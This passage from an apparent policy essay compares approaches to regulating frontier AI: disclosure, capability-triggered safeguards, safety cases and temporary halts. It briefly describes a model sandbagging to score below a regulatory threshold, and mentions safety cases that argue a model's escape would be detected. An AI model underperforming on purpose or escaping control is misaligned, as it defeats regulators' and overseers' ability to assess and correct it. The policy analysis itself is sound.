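| Disclosure first | The developer releases the model | Blocking a safe model | Releasing a dangerous one that everyone has read about |
| Duties triggered by measured capability | The developer releases the model without extra safeguards unless a test result crosses the threshold | Burdening a harmless model because it is large | Missing an ability that the test failed to reveal |
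| Safety case before deployment | The model stays off the market | Releasing a model that nobody has examined properly | Blocking a safe model whose developer cannot prove it |
| Temporary halt that lapses | The model stays off the market until the deadline, then returns | Reacting too late to a sudden warning, or keeping a mistaken ban for years | Letting a dangerous model return because the investigation was slow |

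Disclosure is the least burdensome of these rules, and a legislature can adopt it without deciding how likely a catastrophe is. It works only if somebody reads the documents and has the power to act on them. A published framework may also reassure people more than it should, a complaint Newsom made about SB 1047.

Many developers already say they will tighten safeguards when a model shows a dangerous ability. In 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, 12 companies published or updated frameworks describing how they plan to manage risks as their models become more capable. A law that made these commitments compulsory would answer Newsom's objection about size, because it would apply only to models with dangerous abilities, whatever their size. But a model that sandbags could score below the threshold that triggers the safeguards. If the law requires safeguards at a score of 50% and a model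 capable of 60% scores 45%, the developer can honestly report that no duty applies.

A model's behavior cannot conceal how much computing power was used to train it, though that amount is only a rough guide to danger. Casper and colleagues defend computing thresholds for procedural duties because a mistake usually leads to no more than some unnecessary paperwork. A legislature could use computing power to decide which developers must test their models, and the test results to decide which safeguards they need. This approach would still miss small models that nobody had to test.

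A requirement for a safety case puts the burden on the developer. Its practical effect depends on what the regulator accepts. If the regulator insists on proof that the chance of a catastrophe is below 0.4%, no frontier model will qualify. It could instead accept a narrower argument, for example that a model lacks the skills to carry out an attack, or that the developer would detect an escape within minutes. The regulator would need staff able to find the weak step in such an argument. Large companies could more easily pay for a safety case, so the rule could reduce competition. The law would also have to cover models that a company uses only internally.

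A temporary halt gradually shifts the burden of proof to the agency. The agency can act at first on a credible warning, but must then produce stronger evidence or let the developer proceed. Cambridge's three-month moratorium in 1976 gave its review board time to study the laboratories. The Commerce Department's order against Anthropic's models lasted only 18 days, but nobody outside the talks could tell what evidence would end it.

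A developer that holds the relevant records could wait for such a halt to expire, so the countdown should pause until it hands them over. An agency might also keep renewing a halt without learning anything, which a legislature could prevent by requiring new evidence for each renewal. The agency also needs a question it can answer in the time available. In 30 days it could probably find out whether a repair blocks a particular way around a model's safeguards, but it could not find out whether the model's chance of causing a catastrophe is above or below 1 in 250.
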